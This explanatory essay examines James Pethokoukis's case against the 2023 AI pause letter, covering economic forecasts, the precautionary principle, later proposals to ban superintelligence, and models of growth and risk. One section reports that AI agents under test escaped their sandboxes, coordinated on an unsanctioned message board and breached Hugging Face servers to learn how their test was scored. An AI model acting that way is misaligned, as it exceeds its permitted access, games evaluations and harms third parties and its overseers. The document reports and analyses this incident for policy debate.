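# James Pethokoukis's case against the 2023 AI pause letter

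## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and how did Pethokoukis answer it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. James Pethokoukis answered within days in an essay called "No to the AI Pause", and he has defended that position ever since. He is an economic policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. He draws on economic history and geopolitics far more than on computer science, and his main concern is what people lose when a useful technology arrives late.

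### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than a month before, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. On paper, the institute wanted a reciprocal slowdown that rivals would verifiably join, not a unilateral one by a single company or country.

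The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed the letter on 31 March, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some level. It did not specify the level. In practice the request applied only to frontier models, meaning AI systems at or near the most capable yet trained, and the few companies able to build them.

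FLI proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, build a system of auditing and certification, and settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The signatories also set a broader condition, with no time limit, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-founded confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

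Everything below the threshold could continue, and existing products would stay on the market. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they asked researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Several critics nonetheless wrote as if FLI had asked for a freeze on all AI, and some of their arguments work only against that broader proposal.

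The signatories' fears ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace people. Such minds would be examples of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Losing control of civilisation to them is an example of existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill everyone or ruin humanity's future for good.

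More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's review of the year after publication, that the companies had if anything sped up. Nobody can therefore observe the effects of a pause, so both sides have had to argue from analogies, economic models and guesses about how rivals would behave.

### Pethokoukis and the Up Wing idea

Pethokoukis is a senior fellow at AEI, where he holds the DeWitt Wallace Chair, edits the AEIdeas blog and hosts a podcast on political economy, according to his Foresight Institute profile, *James Pethokoukis*. He also writes a Substack newsletter, Faster, Please!, and published a book, *The Conservative Futurist*, in October 2023, six months after the pause letter.

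The newsletter and the book both divide people into Up Wing and Down Wing. In *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, a 2022 piece in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis argues that this is the most important division in American politics. Up Wingers favour fast technological progress and accept the discomfort and risk that come with it, while Down Wingers take stagnation as a fact of life and expect any gains to go to somebody else. He credits the term "Up Wing" to Fereidoun Esfandiary, a futurist who called himself FM-2030 and coined it in the 1970s. He draws the spirit of the idea from Herman Kahn, a Cold War theorist of nuclear war who later took up optimistic forecasting.

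The scheme fits the pause dispute poorly, because a person can want fast progress and still think one part of it is going too fast. In 2022, Pethokoukis named Elon Musk as one of his examples of a politics of progress, and a year later Musk was the best-known signatory of FLI's letter. The signatories also looked forward to a "flourishing future with AI".

Economic history explains much of the urgency in Pethokoukis's writing. In his book's introduction, released as *An Excerpt of Conservative Futurist* (Hachette Book Group), he notes that American labour productivity (output per hour worked, the main source of long-run growth in living standards) rose by about 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973. Growth then slowed and has stayed low, except for a period around the turn of the century. In *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!* (2023), he cites a calculation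 by Jason Furman, an economic adviser to President Obama, that incomes in 2013 would have been 58 per cent higher if productivity had kept growing at its pre-1973 pace.

Pethokoukis admits that it is harder to explain why growth slowed. In the same January 2023 article, he lists as possible causes an oil shock, the exhaustion of the great inventions of the second industrial revolution, heavy regulation, timid research spending and, last, "too much societal risk aversion." He also quotes the Congressional Budget Office's finding that researchers had reached no consensus. He gives caution a larger role in the book. *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, reports that he treats the slowdown as partly self-inflicted, with the American turn against nuclear power as a leading example. The review also criticizes him for reducing moral objections to new technology to a dislike of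 risk. The evidence he cites makes it reasonable to suspect that caution caused some of the lost growth, but he has not shown that it caused most of it.

His views have not softened. In his August 2026 piece *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, Pethokoukis (2026) referred back to the book and rejected the claim that conservatives should oppose present and future advances in AI.

### The essay

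Pethokoukis published *No to the AI Pause* in his newsletter, Faster, Please!, at the end of March 2023. The exact day is uncertain, but the essay opens with a New York Times report of 29 March and mentions an article of his from that Monday, less than 48 hours before the letter became news. AEI has reposted some of his newsletter pieces, including the January one on stagnation, but no AEI copy of this essay has been found. It is best read as Pethokoukis's own view, not a statement by the institute.

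It is short, a few hundred words, and the argument rests on four premises:

1. Pausing promising research in the past would have done harm. His cases are mRNA vaccines and the atomic bomb.
2. AI could bring much faster economic growth, and with it a wealthier, healthier and more resilient country.
3. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, will gain a large advantage over the rest. Here he relies on a passage by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.
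4. A pause carries within it the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough, and that principle could one day make the pause permanent.

Pethokoukis acknowledges that he is no AI technologist. He takes the case for a pause at face value rather than treating it as a scheme by lagging companies to hold back the leaders, though he could have made that charge, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had not signed the letter. He also sets aside whether a pause could work across companies and countries, including China, because he objects to it either way.

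That last concession weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. If a pause held across all the key actors, as FLI proposed, no country would gain a lead from it, and the premise about national advantage would lose most of its force. The premise matters only if somebody cheats or stays out, and he has just set that question aside.

He also never argues that the feared loss of control is impossible, or even unlikely. He comes closest to weighing the danger when he quotes a speech by Captain Kirk of *Star Trek*, who grants that contact with a vastly more advanced intelligence holds enormous danger but replies that the potential gain is just as great. The quotation conveys his temperament, but it leaves a gap in his argument because the four premises concern the downsides of delay, not the size of the risk. Someone who thought AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe could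 accept all four and still sign FLI's letter. To reach his "no", a reader must also assume either that the risk is small or that a six-month pause would do little to reduce it.

### The vaccine and the bomb

Pethokoukis asks how the pandemic years would have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. They would clearly have gone worse, but that pause would have stopped a whole field. FLI asked to halt only training runs that went beyond the strongest existing system, which involved a few companies, while the rest of AI research and every product on sale continued. A fairer parallel would be a six-month stop to the most hazardous experiments in a field.

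FLI cited such a case in its FAQs, the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA. Scientists had stopped certain experiments that combine genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed which ones to prohibit and how to run the others safely. Rapid progress in biotechnology followed. Makers of mRNA vaccines copy their RNA from DNA templates grown in engineered bacteria, so Pethokoukis's example grew out of a field that once paused and then resumed. FLI's example is also a favorable one, though, because the scientists involved were a fairly small community and there was not yet a biotechnology industry to lose money by waiting.

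The vaccine analogy is partly right. Companies build many products on each frontier model, so pausing frontier development would delay more uses than halting one class of laboratory experiment would. A six-month delay can also matter a great deal when an emergency is approaching. But Pethokoukis chose his example in hindsight, knowing that the technology had worked and that a pandemic had followed. FLI's list of things society has held back contains human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which includes making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Few people regret the restraint on the first three. Both sides can find supporting examples in hindsight, so the vaccine case is weak evidence about a pause whose consequences nobody could yet see.

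In his other example, he suggests that a pause on atomic weapons research in the 1930s might have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. He recalls the August 1939 letter that Albert Einstein, writing with the physicist Leó Szilárd, sent to President Roosevelt, which warned that Nazi Germany might be working on a fission weapon and urged the United States to start its own programme. The date fits a six-month delay, which would have moved the bomb from August 1945 to February 1946. But it assumes that an early pause would have delayed the finished bomb by the full six months, and that Japan would not have surrendered without the bomb by then, which historians dispute.

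FLI drew on the same history that week but chose a different episode. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), in the institute's newsletter of 31 March, described the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of June and July 1945, in which physicists from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, urged the government not to use the weapon to force Japan's surrender. They warned of an all-out arms race and proposed alternatives, such as telling other governments privately about the bomb or setting one off over an uninhabited island. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities.

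In 1939 Szilárd wanted a programme because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, which removed the original reason for the race, and he was pleading for restraint, but the government went ahead anyway. Pethokoukis tells only half of this history, and the full version is more troubling for anyone worried about competitive pressure in AI.

However, it is not an argument for pausing research. The physicists of 1945 objected to the use of a weapon they had already built, and the bomb would still have existed if they had won. Akhil doubts that laboratories under commercial and geopolitical pressure will hold back, and asks whether anyone can still contain the technology. Readers could take his doubts as a reason to stop research early or as a reason not to try.

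The Einstein letter supports the claim that a country should not wait when a dangerous enemy may be about to get a decisive weapon, but Pethokoukis needs a broader claim. The example only repeats his premise about national advantage in a historical case. The bomb also differs in an important way from the systems FLI feared. It was dangerous because of what people would do with a weapon they controlled, whereas the signatories worried about systems that their makers might not control at all.

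### Castro, Orrell and colleagues, and Strain

In the same weeks, other writers published three replies to the letter that overlap with Pethokoukis's essay. They discussed the size of the risk, which he did not address, or argued that existing law can deal with it.

Pethokoukis's interview with Daniel Castro appears directly below the essay in the same issue of the newsletter. Castro directed the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that the reporter in ITIF's *AI's Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) calls industry-funded. He told Pethokoukis that China would not stop under any circumstances, that work on safety can go on alongside development, and that delay would hold back AI in health care and education. He also denied the danger outright, saying that Musk had been wrong about AI as an existential threat almost a decade earlier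 and was wrong again. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a press statement of 29 March, Castro said the critics had no evidence that large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, posed an unprecedented existential risk. He fairly summarizes the signatories' argument that new models have shown abilities their makers did not predict and that later ones may show dangerous abilities, but he replies that AI is "neither alive nor magic". This is a thin reply, because a system can behave in ways its developers did not foresee without being alive or magic.

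AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) is easy to mistake for Pethokoukis's work because it appeared on 6 April on AEIdeas, the blog he edits. The R Street Institute's copy lists Brent Orrell of AEI, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution as its authors. They argue that civil rights law, consumer protection and agencies' power to recall defective products already apply to AI, and that regulators can add new tools as actual problems arise. They also say a pause would delay advances in medicine and energy. But they describe FLI as calling for a freeze on "deployment and research", which is much broader than what the signatories requested, and they warn against a unilateral halt when FLI had proposed one that all key actors would join. Their examples, such as software for the early detection of strokes and cancers, did not obviously depend on anyone training a successor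 to GPT-4 within those six months.

Michael Strain, who directs economic policy studies at AEI, wrote *Kill the Chatbots?* for Project Syndicate in April 2023, and Diplomatic Courier ran it on 16 April. Strain wants governments to regulate how people use AI, not whether its development can continue. He argues that a six-month pause would be of little help if the worst fears are right, and could do lasting damage to American competitiveness if they are overblown. His first point is too quick, since FLI asked for *at least* six months and listed things to do in that time. Strain does at least give a rough estimate of the risk, calling the chance that AI wipes out humanity "a tiny one, I suppose".

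Michael Strain disagreed with Pethokoukis on the economics. He thought that people alarmed enough to want a pause were overstating how quickly AI would change the economy. ChatGPT had just given him a list of five articles under his name, none of which he had written, and he expected errors like that, along with worries about confidential data, to keep hospitals and law firms cautious. He wrote that he would not be surprised if AI eventually mattered as much as the smartphone or the web browser. Pethokoukis had written that same spring of an end to the half-century slowdown.

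## Would a six-month pause have become a lasting one, and what did he want instead?

Six months is a short delay for an economy that has waited half a century for faster growth, so Pethokoukis's case relies on his premise that the precautionary principle would make the pause permanent. He spends only a few lines on this premise in Faster, Please!, adding that AI development would stop well short of AGI, whether the worry at the time was economic or existential.

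### How a pause could become permanent

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that under every version of the precautionary principle, regulators should act even when the causal chain is unclear and nobody knows whether the harm will ever occur. Opponents say the principle treats an invention as "guilty until proven innocent".

Pethokoukis does not explain how the principle would make a six-month pause permanent, but the steps are easy to infer. A pause needs a condition for ending it. If that condition is safety, testing can never fully satisfy it, because testers can find dangers but cannot prove that none remain. Officials will therefore still have some doubt when the deadline arrives. Voters will blame them for a disaster that follows a restart, but few people will miss a medicine that never appeared because of an extension. Castro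 told Pethokoukis something similar about AI products, saying that hesitancy will win until policymakers fear headlines about the opportunity cost of delay. So the officials extend the pause, and they face the same choice at the next deadline.

FLI's wording lends this some support. "At least" sets a minimum and no maximum. Prosecutors must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", whereas FLI would have required developers to prove innocence to that standard. Still, prosecutors do meet it, and the signatories' broader condition was confidence that risks are manageable, which is much less than proof that there are none. The permanence argument holds only if people apply these standards more strictly than FLI wrote them. That could easily happen, because FLI did not name anyone to decide when confidence in a system was high enough.

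Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, pressed the signatories on this gap. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a blog post from around the same time, he asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than continuing. Without an answer, he saw no reason the precautionary principle would not apply forever. Aaronson was less hostile to a pause than Pethokoukis, and wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to win him over.

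The only explanation for six months that made sense to Aaronson came from an academic friend who had signed the letter. The friend said researchers kept writing safety papers about one model, only for the next release to make them obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who wanted to stop scaling altogether, had a more coherent position. On that view, developers could resume once they understood their systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad. That condition is clear, but researchers might never meet it, so clarity alone would not have answered Pethokoukis.

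The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed some of this in its FAQs. It hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate, and it admitted that the wider work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A few lines later it assured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. These answers are hard to reconcile, because laboratories would restart before the new regulators and auditors were ready unless the pause was extended, and FLI could not offer the same reassurance about rivals during a longer pause. Read charitably, FLI meant that laboratories could restart once they had agreed on shared protocols and that governments would finish their part later, but it did not say this so plainly.

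Two commenters on Aaronson's post expected a six-month pause to overrun. Henry Kautz, an AI researcher, called it wishful thinking to suppose that a government moratorium would stop at six months or at language models. Alexis Hunt favoured a pause but would have made it eighteen months, arguing that governments will miss a deadline that is too short and that after one extension it is hard to refuse the next.

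A reader of Pethokoukis's essay offered the American freeze on student loan repayments as a precedent. It began in March 2020 and two administrations kept extending it, but repayments resumed in October 2023 after Congress forced an end. The halt to recombinant DNA experiments also ended, and the scientists who had stopped work were keen to start again. A pause can evidently overrun by years without becoming permanent, and much depends on whether anyone with influence wants it to end. Some of the richest companies in the world would have wanted an AI pause to end.

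### From a pause to a ban

Two and a half years after the pause letter, FLI asked for something closer to what Pethokoukis had feared. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supports going ahead. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. In a poll released alongside the statement, about two in three American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable.

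The ban could be lifted, but the conditions for lifting it are demanding. Researchers disagree about nearly everything to do with superintelligence, and a respected minority of doubters could delay a consensus for decades. The second condition, public consent, does not depend on safety. Voters could withhold it because they fear for their jobs, the economic worry that Pethokoukis mentioned in 2023. But the 2025 statement covers much less than the pause did. Companies could keep training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, though FLI did not say how anyone would recognise that point. Dean Ball criticised the statement for not explaining in detail how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

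On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Billy Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers had a bill with the same aim. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) noted that Sanders and Casar were still promoting their bill on 1 December.

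*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so a permanent ban on those terms would keep humanity from building AGI, as Pethokoukis had warned. The pause in the same bill would be much easier to end, because a government can set up an agency and write rules without anyone first proving that AI is safe.

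Within three weeks, Pethokoukis (2026) responded on AEI's blog in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, writing that people across the political spectrum are averse to the risk and disruption of economic dynamism, and that their calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable". In October, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, named the Sanders-Casar bill and compared it to the commandment against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He recommended Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* books instead, in which a civilisation survives a series of crises as long as its guardians stay calm, and the greater threat is that fear will push people into rash mistakes. The comparison flatters his side, since Asimov's guardians can be patient because a mathematician has already calculated that deeper forces favour them, and nobody has made such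 a calculation for AI.

He was right in 2023 about where some of the advocacy was heading. FLI's second statement also makes it likely that the institute would have asked for more time if it had got its first six months, though laboratories and governments, which had not granted even those, might not have agreed. But the demand for a permanent ban did not arise in the way he described. It came even though the pause was refused and officials never had one to extend. Dislike of risk is also not the only explanation for the demand. AI systems had become far more capable by 2026, and Sanders justified his bill by pointing to recent cases in which AI companies' systems had hacked into other companies.

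In the October essay, Pethokoukis also conceded that advanced AI can speed up the economy even without progress toward beyond-human intelligence. If so, a ban confined to true superintelligence would sacrifice much less economic growth than the permanent pause he warned about in 2023. His objection is stronger against the Sanders-Casar definition, which would cover much more.

### Resilience instead of anticipation

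Pethokoukis wants society to keep building and to deal with problems as they appear. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers once they have appeared, learn from them and recover.

Wildavsky preferred resilience when the future is hard to predict, because most dangers officials guard against never arrive, and the dangers that do arrive are often unexpected. Money, knowledge and skilled people held in reserve can be used in any emergency, while money spent on preventing one imagined disaster can't be used again. Forbidding a risky trial also removes the chance to learn from it. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas called relative safety "a dynamic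 product of learning from error over time". But he accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and know a remedy that works.

Wildavsky's book inspired the policy analyst Adam Thierer's own book, *Permissionless Innovation*. Pethokoukis has had Thierer on his podcast, and wrote in the introduction to that episode, *My chat (+transcript) with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*, that losing America's competitive edge was a much more real threat than the "supposed" existential risk of AI. His 2023 essay had left the size of that risk open, but here he treats it as small. The case for learning by trial and error depends heavily on that judgement.

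By May 2026 the debate in Washington had moved from pausing AI research to approving AI products. Pethokoukis (2026) wrote *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* in response to reports about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Vice President Vance had called in the heads of AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves, and the administration was considering formal oversight. Pethokoukis thought it hardly mattered for policy whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities, since the political debate had already changed. He responded "Yikes" to the idea of approving cutting-edge models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

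A report card, as the title suggests, would tell people how a model had performed without giving officials the power to keep it off the market. Pethokoukis disliked that under the pause nothing could proceed until someone in authority agreed it was safe, and an approval system has the same requirement. Published grades would also fit Wildavsky's approach, because a bank or hospital that knows what a new model can do has some chance to prepare. They would help less if attackers could use the model before the bank had fixed its software.

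Some academics make a more guarded case for resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend it as the overarching approach to catastrophic AI risks. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* allows that precaution is sometimes right but says it needs a stronger justification, especially where investing in resilience could deal with the same risk. That position would permit a pause if the danger were grave enough and resilience would not work, and FLI's signatories believed roughly that both conditions were met.

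The main objection to learning from mistakes is that people have to survive them and notice them, and no one would survive extinction. Even for lesser disasters, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues, requiring very strong evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. One of its examples is an open letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others objected to an AI safety bill on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill. Pethokoukis worries that developers can never prove a system safe enough to satisfy a cautious regulator, whose own worry is that sufficient proof of danger will come only after the damage is done.

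### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

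Hugging Face coped much as Wildavsky would have hoped. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. By the time it made the intrusion public on 16 July, it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. A long pause in advanced AI might have left it with weaker tools for this defence. Afterwards OpenAI published a technical report, gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts and isolated its tests more tightly. Officials writing safety rules in 2023 would probably not have foreseen hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board, although the signatories of FLI's letter had warned in general terms about a loss of control.

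OpenAI did much worse at noticing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. Trial and error is supposed to work by learning from minor mistakes like these, but the company did not learn from them in time. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded models during training for some of the behaviour that contributed to the incident. METR and Redwood did not examine the company's safeguards, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to invent such failures.

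The harm stayed limited partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The next incident is not guaranteed to be as mild, and a defender of resilience needs some reason to expect that it will be.

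The break-in also shows a weakness in the report card. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research system that OpenAI never meant to release, and the trouble began during training. Grades published when a product goes on sale, or an approval process that applied only at release, would have come too late or not at all. Pethokoukis could address this by having the grading start inside the laboratory, before launch. FLI's 2023 call for a halt to training at least targeted the right stage.

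OpenAI's response included a small pause, in which it quarantined the internal model, delayed its most advanced training runs and held back its next product, Astra. It released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill and about six weeks after OpenAI had discovered what its agents were doing. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to resume, so its pause is weak evidence of how long a government would keep one in place. A developer that sets the length of its own pause is more likely to end it too early than too late.

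## Does faster AI progress make people safer as well as richer?

In 2023 Pethokoukis argued that a pause would reduce economic growth. Two years later he argued that slowing down could also make AI more dangerous. Economists have modelled both effects, and their work gives a rough idea of the economic loss from a six-month delay and how much the delay would have to improve safety to make up for it.

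### The Goldman Sachs forecast

In his 2023 Faster, Please! essay, Pethokoukis mentions a column he had written that Monday about how generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could enormously raise American productivity growth. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had published a forecast on the same subject the evening before. The column may have been about that forecast, but the essay does not name the bank, and only the dates suggest a link.

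In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years, and could eventually raise annual world output by 7 per cent. The productivity boost would more than double the pace of the decade through 2022, when growth averaged only 1.3 per cent a year, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* (2023).

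To get these figures, the economists reviewed a database of the tasks in more than 900 American occupations and judged that AI could take over about a quarter of current work. They assumed that it would displace 7 per cent of workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs, and that many of the rest would get more done. The result depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. The boost would be 0.3 percentage points a year if AI could do little more than skim a short article for the main point, and 2.9 points if it could analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital.

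The timing is just as uncertain. The ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology. The electric motor and the personal computer took roughly 20 years from the breakthrough to reach that point. Hatzius and colleagues thought the whole estimate too uncertain to include in Goldman's baseline forecasts.

### What six months would cost

Suppose the forecast is right and a six-month pause delays the whole boom by six months. American output would then be about 0.75 per cent (half of 1.5) lower than without the pause while the gains built up, and it would catch up when the delayed boom ended. Over the ten years, the loss would total about 7.5 per cent of one year's output, or roughly $2 trillion for an economy the size of America's in 2023.

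A six-month delay would be expensive, but the permanent halt that Pethokoukis feared would cost far more. If a halt prevented the whole boom, output would be about 14 per cent lower in every year after the first decade. The loss in one of those years would be nearly twice the total cost of the six-month delay.

Both sums are probably too high for the pause that FLI requested, because businesses could have kept learning to use GPT-4 and other existing products. But AI might raise growth much more than Goldman forecast. If it raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a six-month delay would leave output permanently about 4 per cent lower, because the economy would lose half a year of the faster growth.

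### Productivity since the letter

American productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), though weak hiring may be holding it back. It rose by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter alone, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing.

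The 2.1 per cent is higher than the rate in the decade before the letter but well below the roughly 3 per cent that Goldman's boom would bring. These figures don't separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects productivity. They also don't refute the forecast, because Goldman expected the boom to come only after widespread adoption. Briggs repeated the point a year later in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, saying he did not expect a large effect until more companies used AI in their regular work.

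Pethokoukis has long expected AI's economic gains to take time to appear. In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, published two months before the letter, Pethokoukis (2023) adapted the economist Robert Solow's joke about computers, writing that the age of AI was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. In *The Age of AI*, Pethokoukis (2025) used the history of technologies such as electrification to explain why economists would be slow to declare a new era. In *Productivity paradox*, published in May 2025, Pethokoukis (2025) argued that the negligible economic effect of chatbots so far should encourage optimists. He cited research on 25,000 Danish workers, which he thought showed a classic pattern of technological disruption.

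History gives Pethokoukis grounds for patience. But his argument is hard to disprove, because he can read weak productivity figures as the normal early phase and strong ones as the start of the boom. It also weakens the case for urgency in his 2023 essay. If productivity won't rise until hospitals and law firms reorganise their work around AI, a six-month halt in training new frontier models would delay the gains by less than six months.

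### The case that speed is safer

Pethokoukis made his safety argument in *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 essay in Faster, Please! whose full title calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk". He wrote that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 reduces the total time people are exposed to the danger. He also argued that richer societies can afford to spend more on safety.

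He took both points from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a paper by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee better known for writing about AI and national security. They cite FLI's letter as a recent example of the belief that protecting civilisation requires slower development, and argue that this trade-off is usually an illusion.

Their model starts from the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance per year that human activity destroys civilisation. In the simplest version, δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over the whole future gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). The same total can be added up by level of technology instead of by date:

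X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level and X falls by half. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't raise the long-run risk. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe in this model, because a society that stays at one level faces the same yearly danger forever.

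Nothing in this simple version explains why the hazard should ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The hazard becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Better technology raises the danger and a lower x reduces it. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means a society can always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

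A poor society values extra consumption so highly that the planner leaves x at 1, and the danger grows with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption adds little to their lives, and protecting those lives is worth more. The planner then cuts x, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution, which rises and then falls as countries get richer.

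In their illustrative simulation, the present hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for six months would lower it by about 0.03 points, and FLI proposed pausing only a small part of one technology.

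Pethokoukis's use of this work is in tension with his complaint, in the same essay, that wealthy countries sometimes spend too much on safety. The Kuznets curve falls only because wealthy people become much less willing to take risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies", and one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

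### Risk per year or risk per step

The argument for speed works when danger builds up over time. Nuclear weapons are an example, because each year that rival states keep them ready is another year in which a war could start. Other dangers come from taking a new step, such as switching on a system that nobody understands, and going faster does not reduce the number of steps.

Pethokoukis's ten steps can illustrate the difference. The 0.5 per cent figure used here and the assumption that rushing doubles the risk are both invented.

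| Source of the danger | Total risk over 20 years | Total risk over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for each year | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% for each step | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% for each careful step, 1% for each rushed one | 4.9% | 9.6% |

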